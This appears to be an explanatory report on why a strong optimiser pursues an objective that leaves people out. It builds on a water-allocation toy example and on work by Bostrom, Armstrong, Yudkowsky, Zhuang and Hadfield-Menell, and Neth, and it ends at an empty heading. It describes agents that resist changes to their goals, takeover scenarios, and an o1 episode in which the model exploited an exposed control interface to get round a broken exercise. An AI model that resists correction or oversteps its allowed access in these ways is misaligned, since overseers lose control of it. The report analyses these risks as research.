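# Why a strong optimiser pursues its objective without mercy or fairness, and when it would not

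## Optimisers, objectives, mercy and fairness: the terms and one example

An optimiser is a system that searches possible actions or outcomes for the ones that score highest on some rule, called its objective. A route planner looking for the shortest drive is an optimiser, and so is a chess program looking for a winning move. Economists and engineers have long studied such systems, mostly to make them search better. Since about 2000, a smaller group of philosophers and AI researchers has asked what happens to the people the objective leaves out.

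The worry is mainly about artificial intelligence. Suppose a very capable AI system pursues an objective that omits most of what people care about. One might hope that its capability would lead it to treat people decently anyway, much as we hope clever people will grow wise. It is harder than it looks to judge whether that hope has any basis, partly because words like "mercy" and "fairness" come from human life and need some clarification before we apply them to a machine.

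### Optimisers and their objectives

Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* gives the textbook form of an optimisation problem. An objective function f assigns a number to each possible choice x, and a constraint set S contains the available choices. A choice x* in S is a maximiser if no other choice in S scores higher, that is, if f(x) ≤ f(x*) for every x in S.

A planner has 100 units of water to divide between a factory and a village, and only the factory's output counts. That output equals 10 times the square root of the factory's water, so 25 units of water give an output of 50 and 100 units give 100. In Osborne's terms, x is the factory's water, f(x) = 10√x, S is every amount from 0 to 100, and the maximiser is x = 100. The village gets nothing because the factory gets all the water, so nobody had to write an instruction to deprive the village.

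Because the factory's output grows with the square root of its water supply, the first unit of water adds 10 to output and the last adds only about 0.5. The planner still sends the last unit to the factory, because sending it to the village would add nothing to the planner's score.

An optimiser searches for the solution to a problem. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve the word for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They make the same point about neural networks that classify images. Training has optimised these networks to make few errors, but the networks generally don't optimise anything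 themselves.

Designers can write an optimiser's objective by hand, as with the water planner. In machine learning, they instead write an objective for the training process, which adjusts a network until it scores well. If the resulting network is itself an optimiser, it has its own objective, which nobody wrote. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach the doors of a maze, where every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores in training, but in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives would lead the system to different places. Knowing what the designers specified is therefore not enough to know a trained system's objective.

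None of this is settled theory. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, have no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, according to *Defining optimization*, though people tend to feel that they know one when they see it. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary, or sufficient, for a system to pursue a coherent objective. These doubts apply to a large neural network, but not to the water planner, whose search is visible.

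### Strength, and what it does to the village

An optimiser's strength is how reliably its search finds the highest-scoring outcomes available. In this example, the planner draws k splits of the water at random, with every split equally likely, and keeps the one with the highest factory output. A larger k makes the planner a stronger optimiser.

More water always increases the factory's output, so the planner keeps the split that leaves the village the least. Each random split is a cut at a random point on a line 100 units long. The k cuts divide the line into k + 1 pieces with the same average length, and the village receives the piece at one end, so its average share is 100/(k + 1). The same reasoning gives the factory's average output as 100 × 2k/(2k + 1).

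| Random splits tried | Village's water, on average | Factory's output, on average | Chance that the village gets at least 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 66.7 | 80% |
| 9 | 10 | 94.7 | 13% |
| 99 | 1 | 99.5 | less than one in a billion |

With one try, the village does rather well, and a visitor might think the planner is fair. With ninety-nine tries, the village has almost no water. The objective and everyone's attitude to the village are the same in the last row as in the first. Going from nine tries to ninety-nine raises the factory's output by only about 5%, while the village loses nine tenths of the water it still had.

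The example shows that someone's treatment can get worse without any change in attitude towards them. It cannot show that real systems leave people out, because it assumes the village's exclusion from the start.

An optimiser's strength can also be measured in bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed finding the fraction of possible outcomes that the system ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, then counting how many times the full set must be halved to reach that fraction. Each halving is one bit, so a result that one random pick in eight would match or beat is worth 3 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* gives 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result.

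In the water example, this measure depends only on how much water the village gets. If a split leaves the village 25 units, then 25% of random splits would have served the factory at least as well, so the split is worth 2 bits. Every further bit halves the village's water. *Draft introduction to optimization* considers the same set-up, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and points out that landing on exactly 0, which here means no water for the village, would count as infinitely many bits. Random draws never quite reach 0, but a planner that solves the problem by algebra gets there immediately with hardly any work.

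As that last point shows, one weakness of the measure is that it ignores effort. It also ignores the size of the gain, because it uses only the ranking of outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) looks for a version that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, but does not find a satisfactory one. To use the measure, we must also first decide what counts as a "random pick", which is easy for water and very hard for the world at large. I would not trust a figure in bits for any real AI system, but the direction of the effect on the village does not depend on the units.

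### Final goals, instrumental goals and indifference

A final goal is one that a system pursues for itself, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps with something else. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes final goals as an agent's reason for being, to which it tailors everything else it does. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives filing tax returns as a human example of an instrumental goal, because people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they want. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is close to strength as defined above. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

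Unlike malice, indifference means giving another's fate no weight, for or against. A malicious planner would pour water on the ground to keep it from the village, even if this hurt the factory. An indifferent planner would never hurt the factory for that purpose. If the factory could use only 60 units, an indifferent planner would have no reason either to withhold the other 40 from the village or to send them there.

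Yudkowsky's standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but their bodies contain atoms it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), replying to Yudkowsky, agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice". Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that when such a machine takes a person apart, it makes no judgement about the worth of human life. It has only calculated that doing so leads to more paperclips.

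### Mercy and fairness

Philosophers have discussed mercy mostly in connection with criminal punishment. Ransome (2008), in *Above the Sceptred Sway*, gives three conditions for it: the merciful person has no obligation to be lenient, the recipient has no moral claim to leniency, and the recipient is in the merciful person's power. These conditions fit the village badly, because it has done nothing wrong and may have a strong claim to the water. Ransome also describes a looser sense of mercy, the forbearance of a conqueror who can spare or harm as he chooses. A captor who decides not to kill a captive shows mercy in this sense even if the captive had every right to go free.

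The looser sense of mercy is the useful one for machines. In this sense, an agent shows mercy when it gives up some of its objective to spare another who could not have forced it to do so.

Mercy also depends on motive. Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, lists bribes, the expense of a trial and labour shortages in distant colonies as reasons officials have let offenders off. Some of these may justify leniency, but he does not count them as mercy, because the official is not acting out of concern for the offender's plight.

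An exact maximiser takes the highest-scoring choice by definition, so it never gives up any of its total score. If its objective counts the villagers, it sends them water only when no other choice scores higher. Mercy in such a system has to mean trading away some factory output, which the objective rewards, for the sake of the villagers, whom the objective also counts. Some readers will feel that this shouldn't be called mercy, because the system gives up nothing overall, but the villagers get the water either way.

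Fairness means keeping to a rule of division or treatment even where one could take more. The rule might be equal halves, a fixed amount per household, or treating like cases alike. Tasioulas discusses the philosopher Ross Harrison's objection that mercy conflicts with this last rule, because a merciful official may spare one offender and punish another in the same position. A planner that left 30 units to one of two identical villages and none to the other would show mercy without fairness. If it kept to a fixed ration per household after one village's wells had failed, it would be fair but merciless. So an argument that strength produces one of the two would not show that it produces the other.

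### Three reasons for sparing someone

Suppose an inspector finds the village with 50 units of water. This may be because the planner's objective values the villagers, because leaving them water is useful to the factory, or because the planner didn't search well enough to find the split that would have taken the water away.

If the objective values the villagers, a stronger search helps them, because it finds better ways to give them whatever the objective counts. A crude objective could still serve them badly, but improving the planner does not remove them from the objective.

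Being useful to the planner protects the villagers less dependably. If the factory's workers live in the village and leave when it has too little water, the planner sends water there to maintain output, but stops when machines can replace the workers. Bostrom gives a starker example, a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as cooperation brings more digits. Once it expected more digits from destroying humanity, its conduct would change at once, though its goal would not. Threats are similarly limited, since villagers who can shut the pipeline have leverage over the planner only while they can reach the valve. A stronger planner could be better or worse for the villagers, because it may find new uses for them as well as new ways to do without them.

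Weakness protects the village only until someone improves the search. The planner that makes a single random draw is the pure case.

Only an objective that values the villagers produces mercy in the sense above, but all three explanations fit what the inspector saw. Good conduct in a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave. To tell the explanations apart, the inspector would have to strengthen the search, or change the circumstances so that sparing the villagers no longer helps the system achieve something else, and then check whether it still spares them.

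### The claim and the two questions

This report examines the claim that getting better at search does not give an optimiser a reason to spare anyone or to share. Such a reason has to come from its objective or from pressure from others. Arbital says more bluntly that an AI whose designers aim it badly "will not automatically decide to be nice instead". Neither version implies that strong optimisers are cruel or that kind ones are impossible, and Arbital states in the same place that it is possible to build a nice AI.

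We need evidence on whether strength makes an optimiser merciful or fair, and on which objectives would. If strength were enough, designers could be careless about the objective. Otherwise, the village's water depends on what they put into the objective and on who can push back.

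## Philosophical arguments that intelligence does not bring mercy

Much of the philosophical case goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Someone with that preference could still be excellent at geography and chemistry, and at working out how to avoid the scratch.

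Arbital pairs this with Hume's complaint that moral writers move without explanation from what is the case to what ought to be. We can see that it is sunny by looking out of the window. To conclude that we ought to go outside, we also have to believe that being in the sun is better than being indoors, and more observations won't establish that.

### The argument in steps

Applied to machines, the argument runs roughly like this:

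1. Factual knowledge does not by itself rank outcomes as better or worse.
2. To choose between actions, an agent needs a ranking, so the ranking has to come from something other than its factual knowledge.
3. Once an agent has a ranking, finding a good plan is a factual problem. A paperclip maximiser has to work out how many paperclips each plan would produce, and which plan would produce a lot of them.
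4. An agent can therefore get better at finding plans while its ranking stays the same, and the same skill would serve a different ranking equally well.
5. An agent that foresees a change to its goal has a reason to prevent it, because its future self would then stop working for what it wants now.
6. So becoming cleverer does not by itself lead an agent to spare anyone. It needs a ranking that counts them, or some other goal that sparing them serves.

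Arbital illustrates the fifth step with Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't want people to die and can see what he would do after taking it. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it love people for the same sort of reason. The argument holds only if the agent understands the pill and is free to refuse it. A neural network may meet neither condition during training, so the fifth step describes a tendency of capable agents and doesn't guarantee that any goal will last.

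### Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's narrower one

The fourth step is the core of the orthogonality thesis, to which Bostrom attached some caveats. He gave it that name because he pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles.

Armstrong defends the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He begins by admitting that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay clever for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong therefore sets aside unworkably complex goals and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. His narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He makes no claim about how an agent's goals would shift as it became cleverer.

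Armstrong starts with agents that have unlimited computing power. One example is AIXI, a mathematical recipe for an agent that collects as much reward as possible. No computer can run it, but the recipe works for any reward signal. Armstrong then imagines such an agent designing a practical machine to pursue its goal in our world. Anyone who thinks no efficient machine could have that goal must believe that this designer would fail, and that so would a human society that badly wanted the machine and had a million years to build it.

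Armstrong notes that human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Designers who could copy a human mind to make a machine of human ability could copy its motives too. They could also give the machine goals beyond the human range. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong suggests creating a similar threat inside the machine with a simple component that checks progress towards a goal and punishes the rest of the system when there is none.

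For superhuman machines, he uses an oracle, a system that only answers factual questions and does so accurately. Suppose we connect one to a human-level AI with some arbitrary goal. The AI asks the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then takes the action that best serves its goal. Together they are a superintelligent agent with that goal. This argument seems more convincing than the one about the gunman, whom a clever enough prisoner might disarm, because it relies only on the ability to predict, which any superintelligence would need anyway.

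Armstrong observes that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block detonation because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. But he concedes that his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines that people could really build. He thinks it serves designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals.

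### The alien who pays for paperclips

Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any achievable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient. Under the strong form, pursuing a goal is no harder than the goal itself requires, however odd the goal is.

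To support the strong form, Arbital describes an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, and we would remember to keep harvesting food because we couldn't make them if we starved. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions and reach the same answers without being paid.

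We can run the same test on the water planner that counts only the factory's output. If the alien paid only for output, a human engineer could easily work out that the best plan gives the village no water, though the engineer might refuse to carry it out. The test also applies to kindness. According to Arbital, if we could work out how to be nice to someone for a billion dollars, then a machine could be nice without the money.

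The strong form could still be false. Perhaps a machine would keep wanting paperclips only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and the defect also made it worse at physics. A human working for the alien would not have this defect and would do better. According to Arbital, there is no reason to expect this, but the example doesn't rule it out. The human in the example also learned about the world while wanting other things, and a machine that had only ever pursued paperclips might have learned much less.

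### Four claims under one name

People often use "orthogonality" for several claims of very different strength. The table applies four of them to an intelligent agent whose goal leaves people out.

| Claim | What it says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | At least one such agent could exist | A proof that high intelligence rules out the goal |
| No harder to build | The agent needs nothing that an equally able, kinder agent could do without | A handicap that comes with the goal |
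| Likely | People will probably end up with such agents | Evidence that developers or competition favour other goals |
| Produced by present training | Today's methods tend to create such agents | Tests of trained systems that find other goals |

Armstrong argues mainly for the first claim, and the alien example bears on the second. Neither argument tells us how often such agents will turn up. Arbital states that orthogonality is not a claim about which kind of AI a researcher would want to make, and most researchers presumably don't want one that ignores people. The possibility of such agents is still a good reason to check AI designs, just as the possibility of collapse is a good reason to check the calculations for a bridge.

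A popular argument says that the space of possible minds is enormous, so some of those minds must want paperclips. This supports little beyond the claim that such minds can exist. Arbital accepts that the same reasoning would give us minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, which we would expect to be bad at engineering. To show that wanting paperclips would harm a mind's abilities less than believing 2 + 2 = 5, we need a further argument, such as the thought experiment in which an alien offers to pay us to make paperclips.

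### Why Stockfish fights for every pawn

Yudkowsky uses an example from chess to argue that a system needs no special feature to be ruthless. The example appears in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished from his Twitter posts. Stockfish, a very strong chess program, has no passion or pride, yet it is hard to win a pawn from it. Yudkowsky attributes this to the way it searches for lines of play that lead to its own win, since losing a pawn usually makes a win less likely. We can imagine a version that lets its opponent have a pawn or two once it is sure of winning, but he says it would not be simpler to build.

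We can check this with Stockfish's Skill Level option, which runs from 0 to 20 and lets people play a weaker opponent. Below the top level, the engine compares several candidate moves and sometimes plays one that it has scored lower. The developers added this on top of the ordinary search, as Yudkowsky's argument would lead us to expect. But the addition is small compared with the search, so "not simpler" needn't mean "much harder". The setting doesn't make Stockfish merciful either, because the opponent's difficulties don't affect its choice of move, and it blunders whether it is winning or losing.

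Stockfish's tenacity comes from its search together with a score that can nearly always go a little higher. The rules of chess give no credit for spare pawns. An engine that could search every game to its end, and scored only wins, draws and losses, would have no reason to keep a pawn it didn't need or to give it away. Real engines can't search that far, so they estimate how good a position is, and an extra pawn nearly always improves the estimate.

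Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to have goals that they can always satisfy slightly better with more energy. If training gives a system a messy goal with a hundred parts, he argues, at least one part will probably be like this. He uses this to argue against the hope that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of $170 billion, his figure for the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77, and Arnault won't give us $77 just because he can afford it. Even a slight concern for people might be enough to make a superintelligence spare Earth, but the size of the solar system gives no reason to expect that concern.

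None of this establishes what a trained system will pursue. On that question, Yudkowsky cites o1, then OpenAI's latest model, which the company had trained by rewarding chains of reasoning that reached correct answers. In one security exercise, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found an exposed control interface, and launched a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. Yudkowsky concludes that training an AI on harder and harder problems trains it to try harder. That seems plausible, but this single episode shows persistence at a task, not how the model would have treated a person who was in the way.

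### Would a good enough reasoner discover morality?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose they are right, and that nobody can fully understand a moral truth without being moved by it, a strong form of motivational internalism. The argument then fails at its second step, because a clever enough agent would get its ranking from what it knows.

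*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a machine far cleverer than any human would give up a goal like making paperclips. It uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt when it comes, so he has made no factual mistake, yet he seems irrational. According to the essay, a fully rational man would lose this indifference, and the machine would lose its goal in much the same way. The essay also argues that the machine would have to learn mathematics to take over the world, and that if it can discover mathematical truths, which nobody can see or touch, it should be able to discover moral ones too.

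The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that in the usual story, the paperclip maximiser masters human moral philosophy to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

Parfit's example is good, but it supports a weaker claim than the essay makes. The man already cares about pain, so reason only has to extend his concern to the cases he arbitrarily excludes. A paperclip maximiser has no such concern to extend. The essay answers that once a machine had experienced pleasure, it would recognise that pleasure was more worth producing than paperclips. This assumes that recognising something as good would move a machine that wasn't built to pursue the good, which is the point in dispute.

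Arbital's reply is compatible with moral realism. A paperclip maximiser need not deny any moral truth, and it might predict perfectly what people will call wrong, but its choices don't depend on that information. According to Arbital, most philosophers who call themselves internalists hold only that when a person says an act is right, part of what they are saying is that it motivates them. This is a view about what people mean by moral words, and it is consistent with the existence of a paperclip maximiser. Such a machine would be impossible only if moral truth motivated every mind that understood it. Someone who believes this has to explain where in a long series of calculations about paperclips the moral truth would change the output.

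Aaronson also worries that accepting orthogonality in practice means giving up on education as a way to make people better. One commenter on the essay answers that a child who learns that stealing hurts people may stop because the child already cares about them, while a psychopath who learns the same fact may carry on. Education can therefore do a great deal for people who start with some concern for others. Aaronson says that the professors who became Nazis were mostly second-rate, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. Armstrong lists scientists who behaved evilly, including Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii. Neither list could establish how intelligence and goodness are related even in people, and both are even weaker evidence about AI, because everyone on them had a human brain and a human childhood.

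If moral truth motivated every mind that understood it, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would be impossible. The essay mostly makes a weaker case, disputing only that such machines are likely. It puts the odds of moral realism at about 85% and of the orthogonality thesis at about 50%, and still gives an 8% chance that AI will end humanity. The essay doesn't promise mercy either, since it says we should be killed if killing everyone turned out to be objectively good.

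Another moral objection, made in *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, is that Hume's argument is weak for how an agent pursues its final goal, though strong for the goal itself. This affects how likely merciless conduct is. A machine with an odd goal might behave well for a long time because good behaviour works, but its behaviour would then be as conditional as that of the machine that calculates pi.

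### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, challenge the validity of the standard argument for catastrophic risk. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Their post inviting criticism of the paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, gives the conclusion as the danger of a superintelligence with a goal at odds with human existence. They find that the first premise needs general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, while the second needs only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving given goals. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

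The word "intelligence" is hard to define. People who are good at thinking about the world can usually also ask whether their goals are worth having. If a machine needs that wider ability to escape human control, we can't assume that it would keep its goals unchanged.

An agent that asks whether its goal is worth having needs a standard to judge by, and it will use the one it already has. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, and the more clearly he thought about it, the more firmly he would refuse. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether to keep making paperclips would compare the futures in which it continued and stopped by the number of paperclips in each.

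A machine with enough intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense could outmanoeuvre people, so it may be dangerous whether or not a philosopher would call it generally intelligent. Arbital makes a similar point about definitions that count an agent as intelligent only if its goals are reasonable. A machine that can build structures enclosing the Sun is just as powerful whether or not it meets such a definition.

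Müller and Cannon mainly criticise the inference from orthogonality to catastrophe, which does not refute any of the four claims. Their criticism would undermine the possibility claim only if general intelligence included a tendency to replace bad goals with good ones, and that would be another form of the moral objection.

### The cost of separating goals from abilities

Engineers raise a different objection, which is that many real systems do not divide neatly into an oracle and a goal, as the hypothetical system in *General Purpose Intelligence* does. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes an ideal design with separate parts: a model of the world predicts what each action will do, a reward function scores the predictions, and a planner picks the action with the best score. To change the goal in this design, we replace only the reward function.

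Such a design must compute a lot every time it acts, and it must store facts that are useless for its present goal in case a later goal needs them. Engineers often save effort by training a system to go straight from what it observes to what it does. A water controller trained that way might learn to open the factory valve when the tank is half full, without learning that the village exists. If we then asked it to serve the village, it would have to learn almost everything from the beginning.

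The essay limits its argument to orthogonality "at runtime", which means that a finished system could switch between goals. Commenters pointed out that the orthogonality thesis had always been about orthogonality "in design", which means that we could build a system for any goal. The essay therefore doesn't refute the claim that a merciless agent is no harder to build than a merciful one. It does show that the goal may affect what a system learns. In the village example, this is bad for the villagers, because a controller that knows nothing about them can't take them into account.

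Another objection to the strong form, made in a comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, is that some goals don't fit into world-models that are too simple. That seems right, and it means mercy requires a more complex world-model than indifference does. To spare the villagers on purpose, a planner must represent villagers and have some idea of what thirst does to them. Greater intelligence can therefore make mercy possible for a system that was once too simple for it, but it doesn't follow that the system will start to care.

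Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects in the comments on Arbital's entry to putting 99% confidence in the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. He suggests that machines whose only goal is to expand their own influence might have an advantage, because they needn't spend effort keeping their internal processes loyal to some other goal. He thinks machines pursuing human values are more likely to be at a disadvantage than machines making paperclips. If he is right, orthogonality would fail in a more worrying way, since kind machines would be less able to compete.

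He does not think a small handicap would be a disaster. In a rough model, two projects race to take over the world. The more productive one wins, but luck typically changes each project's productivity by a factor of two. A project that is 5% less productive still wins about 48% of the time. He worries more that people may guess a design is 10% as effective as its rival when the true figure is far lower.

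### Would competition weed out stupid goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by a writer using the name lumpenspace, draws on the philosopher Nick Land and takes up the idea that machines with an advantage will win. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist among all possible minds. But it argues that we should not expect a machine that keeps improving itself to stay attached to such a narrow goal.

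A machine devoted to making paperclips should lose a long competition to a rival that values intelligence for its own sake, lumpenspace argues. People define paperclips in terms of everyday objects like bent wire, so as the machine learns deeper physics, it has to keep translating "paperclip" into its new picture of the world. It must also resist changes to itself that would make it more effective but less devoted to paperclips. The rival avoids the effort that both tasks take. On this view, the goals that survive are those that most agents first treat as means, such as knowledge, resources and greater ability.

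The essay concludes, partly from human history, that goals grow as minds grow. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and they ended up mapping the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. But the people who map it still love their children and enjoy sugar, so human history is also evidence that older goals can persist as minds grow.

The essay also says it would be odd for a machine to be reflective enough to conquer the world and yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the machine could notice this and not mind. People know that evolution gave them their affection for their children, and they don't love their children any less.

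Lumpenspace takes another difficulty more seriously. A machine with a stupid goal might need to win only once, after which it would have no rivals left to punish its inefficiency. Lumpenspace replies that keeping power would continually require more intelligence. That may be true, but a machine can become more intelligent to make more paperclips, and without competitors it could do so slowly. When a commenter pointed out that ants have done very well without being clever, Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't trying to rule the universe.

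The argument is mostly about what is likely, though the supposed burden of translation also counts against the claim that a narrow goal is no handicap. To lumpenspace's credit, the essay lists observations that would count against the argument, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training goals as their picture of the world changes. Who is right makes little difference to the villagers. The essay says that "no love for humans follows", and a machine whose only goal was to become more intelligent would have its own uses for their water.

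Developers' training methods select among machines before the machines compete with one another, and the claim about present training depends on this earlier selection. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* proposes that we should expect AIs to have motivations that lead to behaviour which gets those motivations selected. Researchers have variously guessed that training will produce systems that pursue reward, systems with a patchwork of habits, and systems with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Redwood Research points out that these guesses share a justification, since each motivation can lead to behaviour that scores well in training. Mercy can also lead to such behaviour. If trainers rewarded a planner for leaving the village some water, it might come to value the villagers or only the reward, and its training scores would not show which, as with the red doors in the maze.

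## Mathematical results on objectives that leave people out

The water planner is a single invented case, so it can't show how general the problem is. Several researchers have tried to find out by proving theorems about whole classes of objectives. If a proof is sound, its theorem holds for every system that meets the assumptions, and the remaining question is whether real systems meet them.

### What happens to unmentioned attributes

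*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) begins with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved when his food did too. In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each. A robot, the paper's word for any AI system, receives an objective that mentions only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. This objective is a proxy because it captures only part of what people want.

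Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. Resources are also limited. A cost function C assigns a number to every world state s, and a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Raising any attribute raises the cost, so at some point the robot can get more of one attribute only by accepting less of another. An attribute can be something general, like beauty, or one person's wellbeing. In the second case, the unmentioned attributes are the wellbeing of the people the objective leaves out.

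They prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot's improvements settle at some final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. Suppose the villagers' health is unmentioned and still slightly above its floor in the final state. Lowering it a little frees some resources without changing the score, because the score doesn't depend on health. The robot can then raise its score by spending those resources on an attribute that does count. The original state was therefore not the best available, so the robot would not have settled there.

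The theorem doesn't determine where the floors are. If a law that the planner can't break guarantees the village 60 units of water, the village's floor is 60 and it keeps 60. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that ending at the floor may not be a bad result.

The proof also assumes that everything competes for the same resources, which is often false. If the villagers drink from a spring that the factory can't reach, depriving them of water gives the factory no more of it. If the factory relies on healthy villagers as workers, neglecting them lowers its output. A stronger optimiser might lay a pipe to the spring or replace the workers, so the assumption probably fits strong systems better than weak ones. But nobody has proved that everything people value will eventually compete with a machine's goal.

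### A content recommender in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that ranks posts for a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and the total value is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the sum of the squares of the four amounts is capped at 100. Wellbeing is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

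In their plot of this case, the total value rises, levels off and then falls. They don't give the totals, but we can work them out by hand if we set every floor at zero. Below zero, squaring would make a lower amount require more resources, which the model doesn't allow. Suppose the website starts with high diversity and wellbeing, as theirs does.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Proxy score | Total value |
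|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, giving up one point of wellbeing frees enough attention for about two more points of revenue, so the trade is worth making. By the third row, the robot gives up about seven points of wellbeing to gain one of revenue. It still makes the trade because losing wellbeing doesn't lower its proxy score. The last step raises that score by only 1% and removes all the remaining diversity and wellbeing.

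People don't always end up worse off than they began. If the website had started with 2 points each of revenue and engagement and 3 each of diversity and wellbeing, the total would have risen from 10 to 14.1. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, therefore compares the final state with both the best possible state and the status quo. Here the loss relative to the best possible state is 5.9 from either start. Relative to the status quo, there is a loss of 3.9 from the first start and a gain of 4.1 from the second.

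### When the loss has no bound

With floors of zero, the total in the example can't end below 14.1. Theorem 2 concerns what happens when the floors are lower. The theorem assumes that, if we ignore the floors, the states that reach any given level of total value within the resource limit form a compact set. This means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or has a total value below the given level.

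Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the condition holds, optimising the proxy ends at or below any given level of value, however low, as long as at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. They also prove the converse, that if this is true of every proxy that leaves something out, the condition must hold. One set of assumptions that guarantees the condition relies mainly on diminishing returns like those in the content example.

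Neth illustrates this with an example in which we care about happiness x and beauty y, the total value is x + y, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that includes only happiness pushes beauty down to its minimum. If that minimum is 0, happiness reaches 4.25, and the total is also 4.25.

If we lower the floor to −10, happiness rises only to 4.32, and the total falls to about −5.7. At −100, happiness is still about 4.32, and the total is about −95.7. Destroying more beauty can never raise happiness above 4.33, but the optimiser keeps doing it because each further loss of beauty still raises happiness slightly.

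So the loss can be unlimited only if there is no limit to how low the attributes can go. Neth objects that this makes the theorem too weak to show that optimising a proxy will actually hurt us. For example, if we begin with 2 of each attribute and beauty cannot fall below 0, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, because the optimiser cannot reduce beauty any further.

He also thinks the condition is too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we convert every total into a number between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. The optimiser behaves as before and people still prefer the balanced state, but compactness now fails, so the condition evidently misses part of what goes wrong.

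Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than today's world. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimising the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now. For the village, Actual Balance means that the villagers have some water now and that no amount of factory output would make up for having none. Most people would probably agree with that. It is a value judgement that can't be settled by mathematics, but it is much easier to accept than the assumption that things can get infinitely bad.

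None of these results shows how long the decline takes. In the content example, the process helps everyone at first, and a designer who stopped the robot at the second row would get the best possible result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further assumptions, people can keep the gains if they regularly update the objective. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall outside toy models, when they trained systems on a simplified reward.

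### A formal definition of an optimiser

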